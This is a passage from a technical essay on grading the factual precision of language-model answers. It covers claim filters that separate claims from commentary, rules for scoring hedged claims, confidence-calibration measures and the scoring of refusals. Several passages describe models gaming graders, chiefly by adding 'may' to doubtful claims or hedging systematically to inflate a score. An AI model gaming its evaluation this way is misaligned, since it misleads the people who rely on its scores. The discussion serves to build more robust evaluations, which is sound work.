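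Filtering also changed the ranking. FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact before filtering, but afterwards it tied for the lowest among the five variants that answered at length. The differences between these five and the original model were not statistically significant on that task, so the reversal is weak evidence about which training method is better. But when models score this close together, how irrelevant text is handled can determine which one ranks first.

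VeriScore credited some statements that were not claims. One variant's biography of the singer Mindy Smith included a list of her songs, and VeriScore extracted bare titles such as "One Moment More" and marked them as supported. It marked the line introducing the list as unsupported. A web search for a song title will easily find a match, even though the title alone doesn't state a fact.

These drops include the effect of removing other irrelevant claims as well as commentary. Under the instructions given to the people who checked the relevance labels, statements about the answer, the task or the model are irrelevant, but so are true claims about related people and places, and details that nobody asked for. In an answer about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the irrelevant statements included general facts about what garden designers do. Supported filler like this may explain most of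 the drop, and the paper does not report it separately from commentary. The researchers also treat the drops as an upper bound, because their human check found that the filter often rejected relevant claims.

The method of calculation probably makes the drops larger too. The paper does not state whether irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, but its averages suggest that they do. On Alpaca-Fact, the original model's answers averaged 29.4 claims, of which 19.9 were supported and 15.9 were both supported and relevant. Dividing these averages gives 68% before filtering and 54% after, a fall of 14 points, close to the reported 13. If the four irrelevant supported claims were also removed from the denominator, the filtered score would be 63%, a fall of only 5 points. Removing the irrelevant unsupported claims as well would make the fall smaller still. In the notation above, keeping irrelevant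 text in the denominator produces a drop of $qb/(N+b)$, which is always at least as large as the inflation $b(q-P)/(N+b)$.

VeriScore's extractor is already designed to leave out unverifiable text, so the filter acted only on what the extractor missed. A grader that extracts everything would include more commentary in its list of claims, and these results can't show how much that would change its score.

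### Adding empty phrases on purpose

No published study appears to isolate the effect of commentary on claim-by-claim precision. The closest experiment tested graders that score a summary as a whole. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended phrases with no factual content to summaries and measured the change in score. They chose one phrase, "the document discusses", after searching for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. Another was a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

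Appending a phrase raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on most of the specialized graders, about as much as correcting a factual error did. On four of them (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), the phrase alone scored over 0.2 higher than the original summary. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose because the increase was large, a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date went from 0.33 to 0.76 on AlignScore. Scores from the sixth grader, GPT-4o-mini prompted for a consistency score, barely changed.

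The experiment isolates the effect of empty text better than the relevance filter does, because the summary stays the same. However, the researchers chose their phrases to exploit the graders, and ordinary greetings or disclaimers may have less effect. The prompted model's stability also doesn't carry over to claim-by-claim grading, because a model that gives a whole summary one score can ignore an empty phrase and a claim-by-claim verifier cannot.

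## Separating claims from commentary before verification

A claim filter keeps the claims in an answer and removes the other text before the grader computes a score. Some filters accept or reject whole sentences. Others split the answer into smaller units and label each by type, or extract only verifiable claims. In the Eiffel Tower reply, a filter should keep the three sentences about the tower and remove the preface, the absence statement and the disclaimer, which gives a score of 67%.

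### Accepting or rejecting whole sentences

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with supplied texts and returns a support score from 0 to 1. The service treats each sentence as one claim, and the score is roughly the share of claims that the texts support. The service also reports whether each sentence needs checking. For "Here is what I found." it returns "grounding check required: false", with no citations or score.

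In one of the documentation's examples, that preface followed by "Titanic was directed by James Cameron" scores 0.99. The score would be about 0.5 if the service counted the preface as a failure, so the service either drops the preface or counts it as a pass. The example doesn't show which, because both give nearly 1 when the only claim is correct. A user could find out by adding the preface to an answer that contains an error. Another of the documentation's examples names the correct director but wrongly names Brad Pitt as a star, and it scores 0.54. With the preface added, a score still near 0.54 would mean the service drops the preface, and a score near 0.69 would mean it counts the preface as a pass.

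The documentation gives only this example and no general rule, so a user would have to test absence statements and disclaimers too. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many claims in fourteen models' answers to 222 clinical questions came with a supporting quotation from a medical guideline. The paper includes the full prompt for its claim filter. A program first removes formatting and citation markers, splits each answer into sentences and discards any under 15 characters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reads the remaining sentences as a numbered list and returns the numbers of those that are claims.

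The prompt defines a claim as a checkable clinical assertion, recommendation, threshold or factual statement for which a reader would expect a citation. It excludes questions, transitions, conversational filler, "pure hedges", "meta-commentary about the text itself", sentence fragments, refusals and statements that no relevant information was found. When unsure about a complete proposition, the model should lean towards keeping it.

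This prompt would handle most of the Eiffel Tower reply correctly if the word "clinical" were removed. It would exclude the preface as filler, along with the absence statement, a category it excludes by name. It would keep "It may be about 330 metres tall" because the sentence contains a claim as well as a hedge. The disclaimer is harder to classify because "As an AI model I can make mistakes" is meta-commentary, but "please check official sources" is a recommendation, which the prompt counts as a claim. If the disclaimer stays, the reply scores 50% with a strict verifier and 75% with a lenient one. Evaluators can avoid this by adding their product's standard disclaimer to the prompt as an example of text to exclude.

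The prompt also excludes "background or common-knowledge framing". That makes sense for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to know which sentences need a citation. A factuality grader should drop this exclusion, because background sentences about the subject can be false.

Across the fourteen models, the filter kept 8,033 of 8,775 sentences, or 92%. Ordinary chat answers would probably lose more, because Zhang and colleagues told the models to write two or three short sentences and to avoid phrases such as "Based on the sections". The filter kept only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences, or 44%, and two repeat runs gave almost the same share. Zhang and colleagues found that Haiku often put quoted evidence in its answers, so little of its own text remained after the program removed the citation markers. When one model loses far more text than the others, it is therefore worth checking its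 formatting before concluding that it writes more commentary.

The judges in the document-based part of the FACTS benchmark likewise exempt text that needs no grounding, such as a greeting. When the whole answer gets a single verdict, one unsupported claim fails it, so counting a greeting as supported has the same effect as ignoring it. When an evaluator turns sentence labels into a percentage, counting exempt sentences as supported can raise the score, so the evaluator has to exclude them.

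### Labelling units by type

VERIFY, the grader that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built for FactBench, splits sentences before it filters them. Llama 3 70B breaks the complete answer into units and labels each with one of the seven types listed earlier. Units labeled as facts or claims go on to the next step, where the model resolves vague references.

This handles the Eiffel Tower disclaimer better than judging the whole sentence at once. "As an AI model I can make mistakes" is a meta statement and "please check official sources" is an instruction, so VERIFY would remove both. The preface is also a meta statement, and the absence statement should be too, although a model could label it a fact because the documents can confirm it. If all the labels are right, the reply scores 67%.

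Evaluators who store the labels can also decide later to verify units they first excluded, such as instructions, without splitting the answers again.

FactBench's "claim" type includes assertions that express a viewpoint, so VERIFY tries to verify many opinions. This affected how it ranked two models. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had a factual precision of 68.6%, slightly lower than the smaller Llama 3.1 70B's 70.1%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 30 cases where the gap was largest and found that the larger model used more words such as "solid" and "well-known". VERIFY tends to label statements with such words undecidable, which lowers precision. For example, both models recommended the same guide to the Debian operating system. VERIFY labeled the larger model's description of it as "a solid foundation" undecidable, but found support for the smaller model's description of it as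 a guidebook of Debian basics.

An evaluator could send only the units labelled "fact" to verification, but even FactBench's own prompt doesn't clearly distinguish facts from claims. One worked example labels the statement that a company is "a leading chemical company" as a fact and the statement that it is "a reputable pharmaceutical company" as a claim. Some unsuitable units also reach verification. Two annotators agreed that 82.6% of the units VERIFY extracted were verifiable and self-contained.

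### Extracting only verifiable claims

VeriScore filters claims as it extracts them. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place. Their example of an event is Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993, and their example of a state is Westborough being a town in Worcester, Massachusetts. The extractor skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. If nothing in a sentence qualifies, it outputs "No verifiable claim."

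The extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time. Its input also includes the user's question, up to three sentences before the current one, and one after it. In the Eiffel Tower reply, this context lets it rewrite "It was designed by Frank Lloyd Wright" as a statement that names the tower.

In the comparison described earlier, annotators strongly preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's, even for biographies. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, and the few preferences for SAFE were mostly slight. This is good evidence that VeriScore's lists contain less unverifiable text, but weaker evidence about completeness, because the annotators compared the two lists without counting the claims missing from each.

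The extractor also found only about one claim per creative story, though the stories averaged 34 sentences. This suggests that it leaves out unverifiable text, but an extractor that overlooks claims would also produce a low number.

The definition alone would not remove all commentary, because some commentary describes an event ("The assistant found information about the tower") or a state ("AI models can make mistakes"). VeriScore therefore depends on the examples in its prompt and on the judgment of the model that reads them.

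Huang and colleagues wrote a different rule for MedScore, their grader for medical answers. It classes a statement as unverifiable if it recounts part of the interaction, such as "I spoke with your doctor", or expresses sympathy, such as "Your pain can be very tiring". These statements concern one patient's conversation, so no medical reference work can confirm them. This rule comes closer to separating claims from commentary because it depends on what a statement is about. It would exclude "The assistant found information about the tower", even though that sentence describes an event.

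MedScore also keeps advice, which is much of the useful content of a medical answer. Its extractor rewrites instructions such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" as statements that a verifier can compare with medical literature, and keeps conditions such as "if the pain gets worse". The table compares three extractors on the 300 expanded doctors' replies from Reddit and on shorter, more informal replies from Yahoo! Answers.

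| Extractor | Claims per Reddit reply | Reddit replies with no claims | Yahoo! replies with no claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 10% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 15% | 54% |

Some Yahoo! replies contained nothing to check; one consisted only of the word "powder." The Reddit replies, however, were rewritten medical advice from doctors, so VeriScore almost certainly missed claims in most of the 44 where it found none. In the hand check of three replies, 9 of VeriScore's 10 claims were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39. A larger share of VeriScore's claims were valid, but MedScore produced about three times as many valid claims. Three replies are a small sample, though MedScore also extracted more claims across all 300.

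An extractor that keeps advice by turning instructions into statements could rewrite the disclaimer in the Eiffel Tower example as "People should check official sources about the Eiffel Tower" and send it for verification. Even if a grader has to keep medical or technical advice, it should still exclude advice about how to treat the answer itself.

An extractor can also create commentary that was not in the answer. One Yahoo! reply about losing weight included the words "i have heard of using laxatives". MedScore's extractor turned this into "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss", which is a statement about the reply. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked for this problem in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Their annotators marked an extracted claim as wrong if it failed to "assert a fact about the world rather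 than about the source itself". Only 8 of 1,379 claims broke this rule, while the extractor missed 273 facts. Search summaries contain fewer greetings and disclaimers than chat answers, so commentary may be a bigger problem in chat.

Some newer extractors make the decision about verifiability a separate step. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work through four steps for each sentence:

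1. Return the part of the sentence that contains verifiable information, or "No Verifiable Claim" if there is none.
2. Rewrite that part so that it makes sense alone, or report that this is impossible.
3. Identify relationships that affect the meaning, such as cause, time, comparison and attribution to a source.
4. Split the result into short claims without losing those relationships.

The model does all four in one call. Magomere and colleagues contrast this with multi-stage extractors that improve quality but take longer and cost more. They cite *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, which introduced the extractor Claimify, as one example.

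Across six test settings, their extractor produced an average of 8.1 statements, close to the 8.3 from VeriScore's prompt and far below the 22.9 from FActScore's. The verdicts also matched human labels slightly better, with an average F1 score of 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% for FActScore's. Because the test covered the whole process, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing unverifiable text.

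### Sentences that contain both

Suppose the model had written "Based on your documents, the tower was completed in 1889." The opening phrase is commentary and the rest is a claim. A filter that works on whole sentences has to keep both or remove both. Zhang and colleagues keep any sentence with at least one checkable claim, so the verifier receives the opening phrase along with the date.

That phrase does little harm here, but other openings can affect the verdict. Google Cloud counts a sentence as grounded only if the documents support all of it. The sentence "As an AI model I can make mistakes, but the tower was completed in 1889" could fail because the documents contain nothing about AI models. The same sentence would get credit under a rule that passes anything the documents don't contradict.

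An extractor can avoid the problem by keeping only the claim. In one reply that Huang and colleagues used, a chatbot wrote "Based on their knowledge, most surgeons recommend taking 4-8 weeks off" from physically demanding jobs after an operation. The extracted claim begins with "Most surgeons recommend". Huang and colleagues warn that leaving a phrase such as "They said" in front of a valid claim can interfere with verification. The extractor must also not turn the phrase into a separate statement, such as "The answer is based on the user's documents", because that would put the commentary back on the list of claims to verify.

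Some opening phrases contain information worth checking. If a Wikipedia text says that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, Google Cloud treats "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as grounded. It treats the same sentence as less well supported if the fact is attributed to the government of Ontario. An extractor that removed the attribution would make the two sentences identical and hide the error. Magomere and colleagues therefore try to preserve attribution, among other relationships.

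A workable rule is to remove phrases about the answer, the model or the conversation, and to keep attributions to a named outside source. The table applies the rule to four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Statement to verify |
|---|---|
| "Based on your documents, the tower was completed in 1889." | The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. |
| "Happy to help! It is 330 metres tall." | The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. |
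| "I could not find its cost, but Gustave Eiffel's company built it." | Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower. |
| "According to Wikipedia, Frank Lloyd Wright designed it." | According to Wikipedia, Frank Lloyd Wright designed the Eiffel Tower. |

Whether to remove a phrase like "Based on your documents" before verification depends on which evidence the grader uses. If the grader checks a date introduced by that phrase against the documents, removing the phrase loses nothing. If it checks the date on the web, the date could be correct even though the documents never mention it, and the false attribution would go unnoticed. An evaluator who wants to catch false attributions needs a separate faithfulness score.

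### Leaving removed text out of the score

The grader has to exclude removed text from both the numerator and the denominator. If it records that text as a pass instead, the Eiffel Tower reply still scores 83%, even if the filter identifies all the commentary correctly. In the earlier formula, this means a pass rate of $q = 1$, which produces the largest possible inflation. A better filter then inflates the score more, because each piece of commentary it recognises becomes a guaranteed pass, whereas a strict verifier might have rejected it. To prevent this, a grader can store "no check needed" as its own label and exclude that label when it calculates precision.

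Filters also remove real claims by mistake. If a filter removes $r$ claims and a share $p_r$ of them would have passed, precision changes by

$$\frac{S-p_r r}{N-r} - P = \frac{r\,(P-p_r)}{N-r}$$

where, as before, the answer has $N$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and $P = S/N$. The score rises if the missing claims are less accurate than the answer as a whole. Removing the sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright would raise the Eiffel Tower reply from 67% to 100%, while removing the completion date would lower it to 50%.

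With GPT-4o as the verifier, the Reddit replies scored 82% using VeriScore's extractor and 70% using MedScore's. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to VeriScore's smaller denominator. But leaving out a supported claim also shrinks the numerator, so extracting fewer claims doesn't by itself raise precision. The claims VeriScore missed must have failed more often than the ones it kept, or the 44 replies excluded from its average must have been weaker. A higher score after filtering can therefore come from losing difficult claims.

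### Choosing a filter

The filters differ in cost, in how much of the answer the model can see and in the mistakes they tend to make.

| Filter | Model calls for filtering | Context available | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sentence filter | Can be one per answer | Sentences keep their original wording | Mixed sentences pass or disappear whole | Short answers based on documents |
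| Labels by type | One to split and label, then one for each unit kept | The complete answer | Opinions pass and advice disappears | Varied chat answers |
| Verifiable claims only | One per sentence | The question and nearby sentences | Missed claims | Long, factual answers |
| Extraction adapted to a field | One per sentence | The sentence and its context | Commentary phrased as advice | Medical and other expert advice |

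Whole-sentence filters are the fastest. Google Cloud designed its service to return a complete check in under half a second, fast enough to run before a chatbot shows its answer. VeriScore's extractor took about four hours to process 400 answers on one graphics card without parallel processing. The answers averaged 40 sentences, and each sentence required its own call. SAFE is slower because it revisits every extracted claim twice, first to resolve vague references and then to check relevance. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes per 100 claims for these two steps with GPT-4. These times date from 2024 and current models are faster, but the number of calls still grows with the number of sentences or claims.

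Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that VeriScore's fixed window can miss information from earlier in a long answer. VERIFY avoids this by using the whole answer, but the researchers did not include VeriScore in their comparison of graders, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The user's question often supplies the missing name, as it would for every sentence in the Eiffel Tower reply. The window is more likely to cause problems when an answer discusses several people or products and later refers to one of them as "the second option".

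For a chatbot that answers questions from supplied documents, a whole-sentence filter is a reasonable starting point if most sentences contain only a claim or only commentary. If many sentences mix the two, an extractor that can remove part of a sentence is worth the extra calls. Labels by type suit general chat answers because an evaluator can use them to see whether the filter is discarding instructions, opinions or disclaimers. VeriScore works best on answers about history, science and other factual subjects, where ignoring advice loses little.

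Adding a second filter does not necessarily help. Huang and colleagues applied Core, a filter designed to remove duplicate and unfaithful statements, to MedScore's claims from the three hand-checked replies. Core cut the list from 39 statements to 26 and removed 9 of the 28 valid claims. Unverifiable statements fell only from 6 to 4, so their share of the list stayed at 15%.

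## Deciding what to do with hedged claims

Unlike boilerplate, a hedged sentence usually contains a claim that an evaluator could check against a source, so removing the sentence loses that claim. For example, "It may be about 330 metres tall" gives a height to check, but the evaluator also has to decide how much the word "may" should affect the grade.

### Four ways to score a hedged claim

The sentence contains two kinds of hedge. In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) use a distinction from 1982 between approximators and shields. Approximators such as "about" make the content less exact. Shields leave the content unchanged but either weaken the speaker's commitment to it ("I think") or pass responsibility for it to someone else ("according to her estimates").

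A grader should keep approximators such as "about" because they are part of the claim. If a tower is 328 metres tall, "about 330 metres" is correct, but removing "about" makes it false. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels "up to" a hedge in "a grant of up to NIS 4,000". Without "up to", the phrase would mean that everyone gets the full amount. The scheme also lists "many", "often" and "sometimes" as hedges, so an extractor told simply to remove hedges could change a sentence's meaning.

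The open question is what to do with "may". An evaluator has four options:

- **Check the claim without the hedge.** The verifier receives "The Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall."
- **Check the weakened statement.** The verifier receives "The Eiffel Tower may be about 330 metres tall." Almost any evidence is compatible with that.
- **Drop the claim.** It counts neither for nor against the answer.
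- **Score the claim and the stated confidence separately.** The verifier checks the height, and a second measure compares the result with how sure the answer sounded.

Suppose an answer makes ten hedged claims, and four of them would be true without the hedge. The first rule gives a score of 40%. The second gives close to 100%, because a verifier would reject a hedged claim only if it treated contrary evidence as refuting "may". The third gives no score because it leaves no claims to grade.

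Most answers mix hedged and plain claims. The table adds ten plain claims to the same answer, eight of them true.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Check without the hedge | (8 + 4) of 20 | 60% |
| Check the weakened statement | (8 + 10) of 20 | 90% |
| Drop hedged claims | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Score separately | 8 of 10 plain, 4 of 10 hedged | 80% and 40%, plus a confidence score |

The choice of rule affects the score less when models hedge less. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, and 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong. These figures imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge and 44% were wrong. A grader that ignored the hedges would therefore score the answers as 56% correct. Excluding the hedged answers would raise the score to 60%, and counting them all as correct would raise it to 67%.

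### What existing graders do

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test of short factual questions, follows the first rule. Its grading prompt allows hedging as long as the answer contains the correct information and nothing false. A wrong statement counts as incorrect even if it begins with "it is possible that". The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) must similarly ignore linguistic cues and treat even a random guess as an attempt.

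*Cortex* (2026) describes a SimpleQA grader that leans towards dropping hedged answers, because its "not attempted" label is meant to include uncertain answers as well as refusals. But the prompt mentions only answers that decline or are too vague to make a claim, so the grader could count "I think it is 330 metres" as either attempted or not attempted. SimpleQA results from different graders may therefore not be comparable for a model that hedges often. The term "hedging" can also mislead, because Cheng and colleagues use "hedging rate" for the share of questions a model does not attempt.

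For long answers, the extractor often determines what happens to hedged claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) published the extraction prompt they used to measure how often models state falsehoods. When an answer uses wording such as "may be" or "could be", the extractor includes the underlying association only if it is "traceable to community consensus, documentation, or reputable user reports".

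That condition makes the extractor do part of the verifier's job. The extractor sees the user's prompt and the model's answer but no search results, so it has to judge from memory whether anyone has reported the claim. False claims are less likely to be documented, so the extractor will tend to discard them before the verifier can check them. If it discarded five of the six false claims in the ten-claim answer, the score would rise from 40% to 80% (4 of 5).

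A false claim without a hedge is still extracted, because the same prompt tells the extractor to copy claims exactly as stated even if they look wrong. The prompt's wording would therefore let a model raise its score by putting "may" in front of doubtful claims, though how often this happens is unknown. An evaluator who borrows the prompt can delete the condition on hedged claims and leave the decision to the verifier.

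Magomere and colleagues prompt their extractor to exclude speculation unless the answer attributes it to someone. The extractor has to classify "It may be about 330 metres tall" as either speculation or a fact stated cautiously. If it classifies the sentence as speculation, the Eiffel Tower reply loses a correct claim and scores 50% instead of 67%.

Attributed speculation stays in the list of claims to check, as a claim about what someone said. For "Some historians believe that Frank Lloyd Wright designed it", the verifier would check whether some historians believe this, and one stray web page might be enough to support it. A named source gives the verifier something definite to check, but "some historians" and "reportedly" hedge a claim much as "may" does, so it makes sense to treat them the same way and check the underlying claim that Wright designed the building.

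Models often fail to notice when wording weakens a claim. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested assistants that used stored notes to decide access rights, including false notes that a user called Alice was an administrator. The strongest models did not grant access when the note contained a word such as "might", but hearsay misled nearly every model.

### How judges react to hedges

A judge that reads the hedge along with the claim may mark the answer down. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added an expression of certainty or uncertainty to each answer, and people checked that the result sounded natural. Five judge models then marked the answers correct or incorrect against a reference answer, so the added wording should have made no difference.

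The table shows results for answers originally written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
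| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers contained a hedge. GPT-4-turbo rejected slightly fewer. Human judges' accuracy hardly changed, at 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, though they saw only 100 of the questions.

Some of the added hedges were strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer. Such hedges may explain part of the drop. The judges are also more than two years old. GPT-4o's drop was smaller (from 88.9% to 82.3%) on answers that Bing's chatbot had written.

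A judge that handles hedges well in one task may handle them badly in another. Hedges had barely affected Llama-3-70B in the first test. But when the judges had to pick the correct one of two answers without a reference, hedging the correct answer lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with only 5 for GPT-4o. In a further comparison, where both answers or neither could be correct, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered that to 22.8%.

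Later studies suggest the same thing. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scoring job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. An interviewer may have a reason to prefer confidence, so this is weaker evidence of a factual grading error. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and compared three judging procedures. The probability of the favoured verdict moved by at most 2 percentage points under the most resistant procedure and by 8 to 14 under the least resistant.

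These experiments used judges that read whole answers. A verifier that checks one claim at a time might accept "The tower may be about 330 metres tall" because the statement is so weak, or reject it because it sounds unsure. Removing "may" before verification avoids both errors.

### Detecting hedges

To report hedged claims separately, a grader has to find the hedges. Paige and colleagues tested hedge detection on 5,508 lines of transcribed speech in which people retold a Roadrunner cartoon. BERT, a small older model that they trained on labeled lines, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.908. GPT-4o scored 0.712 with three worked examples in its prompt and 0.536 without them. Without the examples, more than half of what it flagged was not a hedge.

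Hedges are probably easier to detect in chat answers than in the recordings. Many of the hedges in the recordings were words such as "like", "just" and "you know", which are rare in written answers, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4o. But a list of keywords isn't enough, because whether a phrase is a hedge can depend on context. Paige and colleagues point out that "I think" is usually a hedge in "I think it's a little odd", but may not be when someone has just asked "So what do you think?"

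The grader should also look for hedges in the original answer, before extraction. *Manufactured Confidence* found that hedges disappeared when a model condensed text into facts to store. Extraction rewrites text in a similar way, so it may also remove the hedges.

### Whether a hedge should earn credit

The argument against removing hedges before grading is that it penalizes honest uncertainty. "Frank Lloyd Wright may have designed it" and "Frank Lloyd Wright designed it" get the same mark, although the first gives the reader a reason to check. A developer who optimizes for that score has no reason to make a model express doubt, and a judge that gives hedged claims lower scores gives the developer a reason to remove the hedges.

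Models already express too little uncertainty. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write about subjects such as films and diseases, covering a fixed list of facts, and to say when they were unsure. They treated a fact as unknown to a model if it got the fact wrong in all five attempts at a direct question. Of the ten, GPT-4 had the highest rate of expressing uncertainty about facts it did not know, at 6%.

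The argument against giving credit for hedged claims is that a model could put "may" in every sentence and score close to 100% while telling the reader very little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a penalty to stop them from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. Each caption gets a free allowance of hedges that grows with its length, and every extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. However, the penalty counts words, so a justified "possibly" lowers the reward as much as an evasive one.

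Dropping hedged claims doesn't solve the problem either. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express uncertainty in long answers and left uncertain statements out when measuring accuracy. On biographies, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.4%, and its incorrect claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per answer. But these averages imply that correct claims also fell, from about 18 to about 12 per answer. Many of the errors had become statements such as "I am not sure when she was born", which are more honest but contain no claim to check.

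Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model's uncertainty was justified, meaning that it got the fact wrong when asked directly. For the trained Mistral model, this was 80.7% on biographies but only 54.6% on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Nearly half of its expressions of uncertainty on LongFact therefore concerned facts it could supply, which a measure of factual accuracy alone would not show.

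### Scoring stated confidence

Both objections lose much of their force if a hedge can help or hurt depending on whether it was justified. The usual tool is the Brier score. Let $p_i$ be the confidence an answer expresses in claim $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models on multiple-choice questions, defines the score as

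$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If a model gives the same confidence $p$ to a group of claims, and a share $a$ of them are true, this becomes

$$B = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = a$, so the model does best by sounding exactly as sure as its accuracy justifies. However, a model could also get a perfect Brier score by making false claims and giving them zero confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) closes this gap with a reward that also gives credit for being right:

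$$R = y-(p-y)^2$$

The table applies both measures to ten claims, assuming that "may" expresses a confidence of 0.4 and a plain statement expresses 1.

| Ten claims | Brier score (lower is better) | Average $R$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four true, all hedged | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Four true, all stated plainly | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| All true, all hedged | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| All true, all stated plainly | 0.00 | 1.00 |

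Hedging raises a model's score when the model is often wrong and lowers it when the model is always right. A model that adds "may" to every correct claim loses 0.36 per claim.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which also rewards honest confidence. When combined with credit for correctness, the logarithmic score can favour less accurate answers. If the model reports its confidence honestly, a claim with a 30% chance of being true scores −0.31 on average, while a claim that is certain to be false scores 0. If the Brier score is used instead, the claim more likely to be true always scores higher on average.

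The main difficulty is converting hedges into probabilities. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists average probabilities for phrases that models used. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "I think" corresponded to 0.71 and "very likely" to 0.355. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, "likely" corresponded to 0.997 and "highly likely" to 0.008. A conversion table based on one model's usage would give the wrong probabilities for another model.

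A grader can instead interpret hedges as people do. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. This suits an evaluation of what users will take from an answer, even if the model uses the words differently. A language model can also rate how decisive a whole passage sounds, but its ratings need checking. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared several judges and prompts with human ratings of 800 texts, and its final combination of judge and prompt matched those ratings better than earlier setups did.

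Asking the model for numbers directly avoids the conversion, but the model then has to produce one for every claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to do this. Its accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, while its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.239 to 0.268. They also found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together pushed the model towards high confidence in everything. The formula rewards honest confidence in each claim, but the reward for a whole answer also depends on which claims it contains, which can obscure the signal about confidence. *LoVeC* (2025) asks for one number per sentence, which avoids splitting the answer into claims but cannot separate a sure claim from a doubtful one in the same sentence.

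A grader that records only whether a claim is hedged can use a simpler measure from *UNCLE* called expression accuracy. This is the share of facts that a model either knows and states correctly, or doesn't know and marks as uncertain. A model loses credit for the facts it knows if it hedges everything, and for those it doesn't know if it hedges nothing. The measure requires a fixed list of facts with reference answers, plus five test questions per fact to find out what the model knows, so it can't be used for most real conversations.

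For those, it takes less work to remove any "may" before checking each claim, record whether the claim was hedged, and report the accuracy of hedged and plain claims side by side. If the two figures are close, readers learn little from the hedges about which claims to doubt. The comparison needs enough hedged claims to be reliable. An accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten hedged claims, and about 5 with a hundred.

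## Scoring refusals and answers with nothing to check

A user asks what the Eiffel Tower cost, and the model replies, "I could not find its cost in the documents. As an AI model I can make mistakes, so please check official sources." A claim filter removes both sentences and leaves no claims. Factual precision is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the evaluator has to assign a score or leave the answer out.

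Without a filter, such a reply would score whatever share of its commentary the verifier happened to pass.

### Zero, one or no score

Let $r$ be the share of questions that a model declines, $a$ the average precision of its other answers, and $v$ the score that the evaluator gives each refusal. The overall score is

$$(1-r)\,a + r\,v$$

If 80 answers average 70% precision and 20 are refusals, the overall score is 56% when each refusal scores $v=0$ and 76% when each scores $v=1$. Leaving the refusals out gives 70%. An evaluator can also report two numbers, 70% precision and 20% declined.

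These conventions reward different behaviour. Suppose the model also starts declining the 20 questions it answered worst, where its precision averaged 0.40. The remaining 60 answers average 0.80.

| Convention | 20 refusals | 40 refusals | When declining one more question raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
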